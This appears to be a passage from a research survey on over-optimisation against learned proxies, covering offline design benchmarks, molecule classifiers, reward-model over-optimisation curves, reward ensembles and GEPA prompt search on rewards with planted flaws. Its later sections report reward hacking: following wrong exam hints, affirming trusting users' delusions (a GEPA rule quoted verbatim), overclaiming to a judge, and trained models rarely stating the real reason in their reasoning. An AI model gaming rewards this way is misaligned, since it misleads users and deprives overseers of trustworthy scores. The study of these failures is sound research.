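Trabucco and colleagues tested COMs on seven tasks from the Design-Bench benchmark. The designs were superconducting materials, the bodies of two simulated robots (Ant and D'Kitty), the 5,126 weights of a network that controls a hopping robot, a fluorescent protein, and two kinds of genetic sequence (TF Bind 8 and UTR). Each method proposed 128 designs per task, and the benchmark reported the true value of the best one. The average normalised score over the tasks was 0.985 for COMs and 0.750 for plain gradient ascent. Averaging the predictions of several ordinary networks raised plain ascent to 0.852, so this much simpler change achieved over two-fifths of the gain.

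Reporting the best of 128 designs assumes someone can measure all 128 afterwards. The median design is more informative for someone who can use only one.

| Task | Best recorded design | Median design, plain ascent | Median design, COMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.497 |
| UTR | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.608 |
| Ant body | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
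| D'Kitty body | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Hopper controller | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.375 |

Plain ascent failed badly on the three robot tasks, and COMs prevented most of the damage. On superconductors and TF Bind 8, where plain ascent worked, COMs' caution led to worse designs than plain ascent found. On three of the six tasks, the median COMs design was worse than the best design already in the records, which was available without any search.

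Yu, Ahn and colleagues (*RoMA*, 2021) tried the smoothness remedy that Trabucco and colleagues had doubted. Their method trains the network to predict well even with random noise in the design and small worst-case changes to the network's weights. Then, before each step of the search, it adjusts the weights slightly to flatten the prediction around the current design while keeping its value about the same. If a tiny change in the weights can remove a steep slope, the slope was probably not a real feature of the problem. On six tasks, with scores scaled so that the best recorded design gets 1, the best of 128 designs averaged 1.705 for RoMA, 1.589 for COMs and 1.237 for plain ascent. RoMA's results also stayed stable when the search ran for 500 steps instead of 300.

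The COMs results may not generalize. In the same comparison by Yu and colleagues, plain ascent beats COMs on both robot bodies, by 399.9 to 378.8 on Ant and by 390.7 to 341.4 on D'Kitty. The datasets had the same names but different sizes, with 12,300 Ant designs instead of 25,009. Whether plain ascent fails on a task evidently depends on details of the data and the implementation that are hard to judge in advance.

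Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that the benchmark's "true" values come from simulators or other trained models. In the COMs experiments, for example, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) supplied the values of new superconductors. If the surrogate and the random forest both overestimated a design's value, the design would count as a success.

### Checking generated molecules with control models

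In drug design, the surrogate is often a classifier that predicts whether a molecule will act on a target protein. In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (2019), Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues examined whether searches exploit the quirks of one particular classifier. For each of three target proteins, they split the known molecules into two halves and trained three random forests. The first, trained on one half, gave the optimisation score that guided the search. The second, trained on the same half with a different random seed, gave a model-control score, and the third, trained on the other half, gave a data-control score. The search used neither control score.

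Each of the three search algorithms ran ten times on each target. According to *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a set of notes on the paper, the optimisation score rose above both control scores in every combination of target and algorithm. The data-control score sometimes stalled or fell while the optimisation score was still climbing. The gap was larger for the data control than for the model control, which suggests that the choice of training molecules mattered more than the random seed. Renz and colleagues recommended stopping a search when the control scores level off. The section on stopping covers this kind of rule.

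They read the gap as evidence that the searches exploited biases in the scoring model. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, pointed out that this reading assumes the classifiers agreed to begin with. They set aside a tenth of the molecules, added close chemical variants of them, and scored them all with the three classifiers. The scores disagreed even though no search had produced these molecules. For the protein EGFR, the molecules with the highest optimisation scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, had data-control scores below 0.2. The datasets were tiny. The one for EGFR had 842 molecules, only 40 of them active, so each classifier learned from at most about 20 active molecules.

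Langevin and colleagues then calculated the range of control scores to expect at each stage of the search if the classifiers disagreed no more than they did on ordinary molecules with the same optimisation score. The actual control scores did not fall below this range. In two further tasks, they made the classifiers agree from the start, for example by using larger forests that fit the data less closely, and started the searches from molecules similar to the training data. The gap between optimisation and control scores then largely disappeared.

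Langevin and colleagues conclude that the classifiers caused the problem, not the search algorithms. This is only partly reassuring for someone choosing a molecule. Because of the optimiser's curse, a molecule with a high score from one noisy classifier will usually get a lower score from another. The new analysis removes the evidence for an additional, extremal failure among unfamiliar molecules but, as they acknowledge, does not show that no such failure occurred. Their comparison also has little data where the search pushes scores above those of any ordinary molecule.

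A control model can therefore reveal errors that come from one random seed or one sample of data. To interpret the gap, a searcher needs to know how much the models disagree on ordinary inputs with equally high scores. Knowing that the models have similar average accuracy is not enough, because the original classifiers had that too.

Control models cannot reveal errors that they share with the surrogate. All three forests described a molecule by the same 1,024 yes-or-no entries about its substructures, so each forest gave the same score to any two molecules with identical entries. None had learned whether a chemist could make the molecule. Some of the high-scoring molecules in the original experiment contained reactive groups or long chains that nobody could realistically synthesise. Even in the tasks where the control scores stayed close to the optimisation score, Langevin and colleagues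 found molecules with long runs of sulphur bonds and repeated rings that no drug chemist would want. A control model also leaves less data for training the surrogate, which is a serious problem for a project with only 40 active molecules.

### Newer results on ranking, search paths and audits

Recent work makes the same diagnosis as work from 2021 but gives different advice. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) still describes the core challenge as searches that drift to designs the surrogate overrates, and *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) adds that errors build up as the search moves away from the data. The methods have improved, at least on the benchmark. In *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) train a network to rank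 good designs above bad ones rather than to predict their values. Each training example pairs a design from the top fifth of the records with a worse one, and the network is penalized unless it scores the better design higher by a set margin.

The best of 128 designs from this method scored 0.941 on Ant, compared with 0.293 for plain ascent in the COMs experiments. On superconductors, this method scored 0.506 and plain ascent 0.518. These figures come from separate experiments, so small differences mean little, but they suggest that five years of research have mostly improved results on tasks where plain ascent did very badly, with little gain where it already worked.

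Ranking still requires relevant data. Lyu and colleagues derive an upper limit on the ranking error, and this limit grows with the average distance between the near-best designs and the recorded ones. They conclude that beyond some distance no offline method can avoid over-optimism. An upper limit alone cannot establish that, because it shows only that the guarantee disappears. But in their test on a standard two-variable function, ranking errors increased with distance from the data for every method they tried.

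Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, review proofs that some problems are impossible to solve well from any reasonable number of recorded examples, even though they are easy to solve with access to the true values and those values are easy to predict accurately on average. This can happen because a model can get almost all of its predictions right even when the records contain too little information about where the best solution lies.

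Qian and colleagues then ask where a surrogate does have to be accurate, and prove for three kinds of search that accuracy along the search's own path is enough. One of the three is gradient descent on a convex (bowl-shaped) function, where the aim is to find the lowest point. Let G be the steepest true slope, D the width of the search space, and ζ the largest error in the surrogate's gradient along the path. With a suitable step size, the average of the first T points is worse than the best possible solution by at most

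(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD.

More steps shrink the first term but not the second, so beyond some point only a better surrogate can improve the guarantee. This gives some support to the COMs approach of training the network where the search will go, although COMs trains it to give low predictions there, not accurate ones. In practice nobody knows the true values along the path, and Qian and colleagues say that the theorem motivates their method but does not guarantee its success. Their method imitates plausible search paths through the recorded designs. Among 25 methods tested on five tasks, it had the best average rank, 3.1, ahead of a ranking method at 4.8.

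Some engineers use a simpler safeguard. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) measures how far a proposed wing is from its 20 nearest neighbours in the training data and restricts the search to wings within a fixed distance.

Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that a surrogate can have nearly perfect average accuracy and still select the worst candidate available. They recommend testing its choices directly. The tester draws a pool of candidates, lets the surrogate choose one, measures its true value, and repeats with new pools. If 59 choices in a row turn out well, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such choices fail. Checking random candidates instead takes far more measurements. With pools of 100, a fault in one candidate out of 2,000 could spoil 5% of the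 choices, and ruling out a fault that rare would take about 6,000 random checks without a failure.

Across 432 trained surrogates, the results of this audit had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 with actual search performance at the larger measurement budgets. For R², the usual measure of accuracy, the correlation fell as low as 0.33. The audit needs some true measurements, so it cannot be used in a strictly offline setting, and it must be repeated whenever the surrogate is retrained.

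### What changes when the design is a prompt

Prompts are made of discrete words, so a search can't adjust them in small steps along a gradient. Design methods face the same problem with proteins and DNA, and they solve it by searching in a continuous space. RoMA, for instance, trains one network to turn each discrete design into a list of numbers and another to turn the numbers back into a design. The same approach could work for prompts, but a point that scores well in the continuous space may not correspond to any sensible text. Most prompt searches instead have a language model write candidates and then score them. This is less effective at finding a surrogate's errors than following its gradient, and it tends to produce readable prompts, much as restricting the search to familiar designs would. However, choosing the highest-scoring candidates still favors those whose surrogate scores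 are too high.

The larger difference is that a prompt's quality, unlike a molecule's properties, depends on the answers that a particular language model gives to particular questions. Those answers can vary from one run to the next. A surrogate that scores the prompt directly has to predict the model's behaviour as well as the quality of the result, and replacing the model can make the surrogate's training records obsolete.

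Small edits to a prompt can also have large effects, as when adding an instruction to think step by step turned a right answer about the gardener's plants into a wrong one. This weakens the case for RoMA's smoothness assumption. It also makes a distance limit like the one the glider designers used harder to apply, since "always give a refund" and "never give a refund" may be close together in a numerical description of the text but produce opposite behaviour.

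If a judge scores the model's answers instead of the prompt, the search can exploit an error in the judge only if some prompt gets the model to write an answer that triggers it. A model that is more capable or follows instructions more closely can produce a wider range of answers, so the search can exploit more of the judge's errors.

Prompts are quicker to test than molecules, since trying one out takes seconds. If a team has correct answers for even a few dozen questions, it can run the kind of audit that Ma and Zhao describe. For a predictor like the one in Prompt-OIRL, each question can serve as one round.

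## Selecting answers with a reward model: the rise and fall of true quality

This case involves selecting a model's answers rather than its prompts. It is relevant because the researchers could measure both the proxy score and the true metric throughout the search, with up to 60,000 candidate answers per question.

### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues studied how true quality changes as a search optimizes more strongly against a reward model. Neighbouring points on the resulting curve differ only slightly, so measuring it with human judgements would have taken a huge number of labels. They instead used the score of a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true metric.

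A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and the researchers labelled the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They made 100,000 of these comparisons, set aside 10,000 for testing and used the rest to train proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then maximised a proxy's score, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and used the gold model only to measure the result. The gold scores are scaled so that the original model's answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

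A single batch of answers to each question is enough to estimate the whole best-of-n curve. Suppose a question has N answers, ranked from the lowest proxy score to the highest. In a random draw of n answers, best-of-n selects answer i if the draw includes it and the other n − 1 all come from the i − 1 answers ranked below it. This has probability C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying each answer's gold score by this probability and summing gives the expected true quality of best-of-n, for every n up to N.

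On a single question, the gold score can change erratically as the number of candidate answers grows. One riddle asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, a small proxy model scored "A sponge" highest, and that answer had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, the top answer was a sentence about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole definition above the correct answer, so it makes mistakes too. The experiment measures how far a small model's preferences depart from a large one's, and it can't detect errors that both models make.

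### How far best-of-n moves the answers

To measure the amount of search, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n, they calculated it as

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula can be derived from the answers' ranks. Let u be the share of the model's possible answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density for the best answer, which is log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]. Since E[log u] = −1/n for the best answer, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

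This derivation assumes that each answer has a unique score and a probability so small that no answer is sampled twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that in general the formula is only an upper bound. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 150, this guarantees an error below 0.05 nats only if the most likely answer has a probability of about one in a million or less. Long free-form answers may well meet this condition, but short ones do not. If a model can only say yes or no, with equal probability, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 4.0 nats at n = 150 and keeps growing with n.

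### Where true quality peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and R(d) the average gold score after the search. Gao and colleagues found that these two curves fit their results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

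They suggest an interpretation based on Goodhart's law. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, and true quality initially rises at rate α. The difference between these two slopes is regressional Goodhart, the part of the apparent gain that is due to noise. The β term, which eventually lowers true quality, is mostly extremal Goodhart.

For example, suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. The slope of R is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/(2β) = 2. True quality therefore peaks at a divergence of d² = 4 nats, which corresponds to n near 150.

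| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The first ten answers achieve 83% of the possible gain, so stopping there gives up little here. Drawing 1,000 instead of 150 loses only 5%, and quality doesn't fall back to its starting level until about 24 million draws. But the proxy score keeps rising throughout, so it doesn't show where true quality peaks. Finding the peak without a gold model takes other methods, such as HedgeTune and KL-based bounds, which the section on stopping covers.

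The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to improve the answers, and also to make them worse. Best-of-n only picks among the original model's answers, so its KL grows roughly with log n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model the previous step produced, and KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the two looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. KL is therefore a poor scale for comparing methods, though it is useful within one method.

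### Proxy size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies gave better results with both methods, and β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same for every proxy size, so the formula predicts a later and higher peak for a larger proxy. Training on more comparisons also raised true quality and reduced over-optimisation, though the trend was less smooth. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, but training once on 8,000 did.

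When a 6-billion-parameter model wrote the answers instead of a 1.2-billion-parameter one, the gold score started higher and rose less, but it peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. Only two sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence that stronger models don't exploit a proxy more.

The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not improve the gold score. It made training settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against divergence, much as stopping early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

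They also used the reinforcement-learning curve to estimate the effect of having people label new answers and retraining the proxy during the search. Splitting a search of total distance d into k equal stages, with a new proxy for each, would add βd·log k to the final quality, assuming that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the stages' distances add up to d. The gain comes entirely from the β term, so new labels would counter the extremal part of the problem but not the regressional part.

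### A 2026 law for the amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence, the best achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

They derive it from a simple model, in which the true quality of every possible answer is an independent normal draw with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is suitable for any given prompt. In this model, the gain cannot exceed

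σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The K in this limit reflects the amount of search. The best of n normal draws lies about σ√(2 log n) above the average, and selecting it takes about log n nats. The M reflects the amount of data behind the proxy. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt, and the data contain no information about any others. Even an unlimited search can therefore do no better than find the best of those 2pM answers. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons comes within a constant factor of the limit, even with noisy labels.

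To test the law, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The training data ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so larger datasets contained more prompts. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold score reached at any n.

For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line. These results rule out a gain that grows by a fixed percentage each time the data doubles. √log M is harder to distinguish from log M, which explained 99.0% for the same proxy and did slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √log M fit significantly better. Either way, returns diminish quickly. Going from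 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M only from 2.53 to 3.55.

In both studies, quality first rises with √K. The studies differ on small datasets, where the new results show no sign of a threshold near 2,000 comparisons.

More importantly, the new law explains why true quality levels off but not why it falls. In the theory, the proxy that comes close to the limit is the expected true quality given the data. This proxy is right on average about whatever the search selects, so quality levels off when the useful data run out. Trained reward models are not guaranteed to be right on average about the answers they select. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold score to pick the best n, so their peaks show what a searcher could achieve by knowing exactly when to stop.

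Their advice is to let K grow in step with log(pM), which for best-of-n means drawing answers roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. A team with ten times as much relevant data could search about ten times as many answers. This doesn't give a starting number of answers, because nobody knows p for a real set of prompts.

### When a more accurate judge gives worse results

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons remain about equally reliable under search. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found otherwise for language-model judges. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes as labels, and then trained smaller judges to imitate it. Some gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. As a language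 model wrote new stories, these judges compared them, and the model trained on their preferences.

On a fixed set of stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size. Yet the verdict-only judges produced the better peak model in seven of eight matched comparisons. One reasoning judge was also more useful partway through its training, when its accuracy was 79.2%, than at the end, when it was 82.3%. In another run with a reasoning judge, the model's gold rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. At the same point, a model using a judge with no special training had a rating of 542.

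The size of the story-writing model also mattered, at least with reasoning judges. The gold rating peaked around step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter model and around step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter model. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that larger models do not over-optimise sooner, although the training methods differ and steps are not the same measure as KL.

The ranking of the judges may partly reflect the biases of the gold judge, which was a verdict-only model from the same family as the others. When a different, larger model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of run, it chose the verdict-only story in 42, or about half. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only run's peak began with the same line. Few readers would consider those the model's best stories, so the search may have been exploiting the gold judge as well.

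### Ensembles of reward models

If one proxy overrates an answer by mistake, another may not. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the gold-model experiment with five proxies instead of one. All five started from the same language model and learned from the same comparisons, but with different random seeds. The gold model had 7 billion parameters. In some runs, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to match roughly how often human annotators disagree.

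They tried three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest of the five, and the average minus a penalty proportional to their variance. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, the lowest score and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation. Final quality was up to about 30% higher than with a single proxy, and up to about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. The plain average still over-optimised with noisy labels, since one proxy's very high score can raise it.

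In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. Eliminating it with a single proxy required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered quality. So the KL penalty may be more useful alongside a better score than it was on its own.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. They used human preferences instead of a gold model's labels and varied how different the proxies were. They trained a language model from scratch five times and turned each version into five reward models. All 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but they disagreed about the answers selected by a search, especially if they came from different original training runs. On a summarisation task, summaries selected with a single large proxy beat the original model's 85.3% of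 the time. The figure was 87.3% with an ensemble from one original run and 90% with an ensemble from five.

Even the more varied ensembles shared errors. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of answers contained a list, and people preferred these no more often than they rejected them. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the answers contained a list. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble rewarded quality, and left out numbers when it rewarded factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues think the reward models disagree usefully about answers similar to their training data, but all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on less similar ones.

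Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much such overlap costs. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean score is only as reliable as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. At ρ = 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7, and no number of judges is worth more than 2. In a test with real reward models, four were worth about 1.5. That figure may be too low, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by all four.

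As with the control models for molecules, comparing judges cannot reveal an error that they all share. If all five judges add a point when an answer contains a list, the variance between their scores stays the same and the lowest score also rises by a point. The variance penalty and the lowest-score rule therefore fail for the same reason as the average. Afrin and Shihab prove that the searcher can never distinguish a shared error from a real difference in quality using scores alone, because both produce the same numbers, so the searcher needs outside evidence about the true metric.

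Choosing judges from different developers does not necessarily solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on mathematics questions, using the average verdict of the model itself and three others from different developers as the reward. The model's accuracy improved at first and then declined while the average verdict kept rising. The questions had known answers, so measuring this decline did not require a gold model.

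### From selected answers to searched prompts

The support team's judge has the same weakness as these reward models, because a prompt search also selects for answers that the judge overrates. But the search may not follow the same curve. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a judge that gives every answer the same extra points does no harm, since the ranking stays the same. Other errors can make quality decline and later recover, or decline from the start, so the team can't assume that even a short search is safe.

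The KL scale is harder to transfer to prompts. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as before, because the answer has to appear among the n draws to win. A new prompt has no such limit. The last section's prompts "never give a refund" and "always give a refund" differ by one word. If the model approves a refund in 1% of its replies under the first and 99% under the second, changing that word moves the distribution of replies by at least 4.5 nats, further than choosing the best of 150 answers does. Rewording all of a 1,000-word prompt might hardly change the replies. Limiting a prompt's length or the number of edits therefore does not determine how far the model's outputs move.

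A team with access to the model's token probabilities can directly measure how far a new prompt shifts the model's replies. It samples replies under the new prompt, calculates how much more likely each one is under the new prompt than under the old, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. This would show which edits change behaviour most, but not where quality peaks, since even best-of-n and reinforcement learning peaked at very different distances with the same kind of proxy.

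The best-of-n formula applies to prompts in one narrow sense. If a program draws n prompts independently and keeps the one with the highest score, this selection moves the choice of prompt at most log n − (n − 1)/n from the program's usual proposals. But those proposals may already produce replies very different from those the team's current prompt produces. In a search with several rounds, each winner also changes what the program proposes next, so the bound for one round does not cover the whole search.

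## Prompt search on reward functions with deliberate flaws

Prompt search can change a model's replies substantially, but it produces a prompt that people can read. The weights changed by reinforcement learning are much harder to interpret. If a search exploits a flaw in its score, the exploit may therefore be easier to spot in a prompt. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, tested this idea with three reward functions, which turn each answer into a proxy score. They planted a flaw in each function, then maximised the reward with both prompt search and reinforcement learning. Because they knew the flaws, they could measure the true metric alongside the reward and knew what to look for in the prompts.

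### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

The experiments used GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) to search for prompts. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *GEPA* that reinforcement learning wastes information, because it learns from only a number and often needs thousands of attempts. A language model can instead read an attempt and write down what went wrong. In GEPA, one model, the executor, does the task, and another, the optimiser, rewrites the executor's system prompt.

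1. The search starts with one system prompt and two sets of examples, one for learning and one for comparing prompts.
2. The executor attempts a small batch of learning examples. The program records its answers, their scores and any written feedback.
3. The optimiser reads these records, works out what to change and writes a new prompt.
4. The executor tries the same batch again with the new prompt. If the score improves, the program runs the new prompt on all the comparison examples and adds it to a pool.
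5. The program picks a prompt from the pool to rewrite next, and repeats until it has used up its budget. It returns the prompt with the best average score on the comparison examples.

The choice in step 5 depends on performance on individual examples as well as on the average. Suppose the pool holds three prompts with these scores:

| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average |
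|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.43 |

GEPA will not build on prompt B, which has the second-best average but is not the best on any example. It picks A three times in four and C one time in four, because C may contain a lesson about the fourth example that A lacks. This preserves specialised strategies, but it can also preserve an exploit that raises the score on only some examples.

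How much the optimiser learns about the score depends on the feedback it gets. In *Object Aligner* (2026), which tests a way of scoring structured data, GPT-5 rewrote the prompts using either a numerical score for each answer or the score plus a text explanation of it. Detailed feedback should speed up legitimate improvement, but it could also help an optimiser find what the scorer fails to check.

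### Three rewards with a planted flaw

The first setting uses MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Half the questions include a hint that points to a wrong answer. The reward function gives credit for the hinted answer when there is a hint, and for the correct answer otherwise. The true metric is how often the model answers correctly.

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and otherwise picks at random among the three wrong options. If it ignores the hints, its accuracy is 80%, but its average reward is about 0.43, because on hinted questions it earns credit only when its wrong answer matches the hint. If it follows every hint, its average reward rises to 0.90 and its accuracy falls to 40%.

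In the second setting, simulated users describe false or speculative beliefs, for example that their tiles are tracking them. The model also sees notes from earlier conversations, which show whether the user checks advice with other people or follows an AI's advice without question. The reward function favours agreeing with the trusting users and correcting the sceptical ones. The true metric is whether the model avoids encouraging false beliefs with both kinds of user. Biddulph and Carroll wanted this setting to imitate how training on users' ratings can produce flattery, as it did in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

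The third setting is a word game. The model builds a chain in which each pair of neighbouring words suggests a common phrase, so ROCK can lead to ROLL ("rock and roll") and ROLL to DICE ("roll the dice"). It then criticises its own chain, and an LLM judge reads both. If the model admits that a link is weak, the judge may reject it, so the model gets a higher reward by insisting that every link is sound. The chain's true quality depends only on whether the links are valid, not on the model's remarks about them.

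GEPA and reinforcement learning both produced frequent exploitation in all three settings, though in two of them reinforcement learning reached a higher reward than any GEPA prompt. To compare how visible the exploits were, Biddulph and Carroll took prompts and trained models with a range of exploitation rates and checked whether each prompt described the exploit and whether each trained model mentioned it in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Most of the prompts that led to frequent exploitation described the exploit, while models trained to exploit the flaw about as often mentioned it less consistently.

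This comparison favours prompts. A GEPA prompt has to get a new behaviour out of an unchanged model, and the most direct way is to ask for it. Training puts the behaviour in the model's weights, so a trained model can show it without writing anything down. The researchers also chose settings in which the exploit takes no reasoning. In programming tasks, an exploit usually takes planning, and a trained model's chain of thought often reveals it, so the advantage of prompts is probably smaller there.

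The setting with trusting users allows a fairer comparison because it compares one chain of thought with another. In this setting, models using the GEPA prompt explained why they agreed with some users and corrected others. The trained models sometimes wrote that they did not believe what they were telling a user, but very rarely mentioned the user's trust as the reason.

### An exploit written as a rule

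The GEPA prompt for that setting tells the model to first sort users into sceptics, who consult doctors, lawyers or union representatives and cross-check facts, and believers, who follow advice without review. It says to treat a sceptic's belief as a delusion, a stress reaction or a mistake in reasoning, but for a believer it says: "The user's suspicion is objectively true and supported by hidden knowledge or advanced tech."

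The prompt applies the same distinction to practical advice. A sceptic who worries about surveillance should hear about therapy, while a believer should hear about encryption and shielding. A reader can see that something is wrong with these instructions without knowing how the reward function works. Finding the problem by reading transcripts would take longer, because each conversation shows only one type of user and a polite correction of a sceptic looks like good behaviour.

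The prompt also asks for an empathetic greeting, short paragraphs, no headings and a lot of bold type. Such instructions can make the important rule hard to find, especially in a long prompt. According to *PREFPO* (2026), existing prompt-search methods can produce prompts 14.7 times as long as the originals, or prompts in which 34% of the content is repetition. Biddulph and Carroll developed an automatic way to remove instructions that contribute nothing to the reward. In this prompt, it left little more than the two types of user and a few guidelines for answering each.

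A readable prompt can also reveal other features of a reward function. GEPA's prompts often told the model to send sceptical users to mental health professionals, because one criterion for those users was that the answer suggest talking to a human. Biddulph and Carroll propose running a prompt search on a reward function before training on it. The prompt could show designers that the data contains stray hints in the exam setting, and that the judge should not see the model's comments in the word game.

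### Removing the exploitative rules

An exploit written into a prompt can be deleted. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model remove the exploitative instructions from GEPA's prompts and leave the rest, a step they call sanitising. In the short version of the trusting-user prompt, this removed the two types of user and all the advice for believers. It kept the instruction to say that there is no scientific evidence for the belief and to offer professional-sounding advice, such as seeking therapy.

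In general, the reward fell, true performance rose and the model exploited the flaw less often. The exam setting shows why the reward has to fall. Suppose a prompt makes the model follow every hint but also contains good advice that raises the share of answers it knows from 80% to 84%. With the whole prompt, the reward is 0.92 and accuracy is 42%. Removing the rule about hints lowers the reward to about 0.45 and raises accuracy to 84%, which is better than before the search. A team that could see only the reward would conclude that the edit had made the prompt worse.

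The researchers had planted the flaws, so they could check whether the edit had worked. A team that didn't know the flaws in its reward function would have to decide from the text which rules are exploitative. That is easy for a rule like "confirm the user's delusion", but harder for one like "use more confident wording", which might help users or might only raise the judge's score.

In a few cases, the editing model deleted the main description of the exploit but left wording that still encouraged it, so exploitation fell but did not stop. In the exam setting, some hints were fake Python scripts that appeared to grade the model against a particular answer. A prompt that never mentioned hints but described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often. In the trusting-user setting, an instruction to use words such as "Quantum"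 and "Surveillance" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Examples of the exploit can also teach it to the model without stating a rule.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that people can read a prompt without being able to predict what it will do. *GEPA* (2025), an earlier version of the GEPA paper, illustrates this with an experiment that reversed the reward, so that the search looked for instructions that made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The search could add distractions such as trivia, but it could not contradict the task or leave out anything the model needed. The instruction it found cut the model's success rate on 30 problems from 76% to 10%.

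That search was looking for harmful distractions, whereas hiding what a prompt does has no benefit in an ordinary search. Biddulph and Carroll never saw GEPA produce a completely unintelligible prompt, though methods that choose words by following a gradient can produce prompts that look like random characters. They do not expect GEPA to write unintelligible prompts unless someone trains the optimiser to do so. Even so, a team that edits a prompt should test the model's behaviour again.

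### What a prompt search can miss

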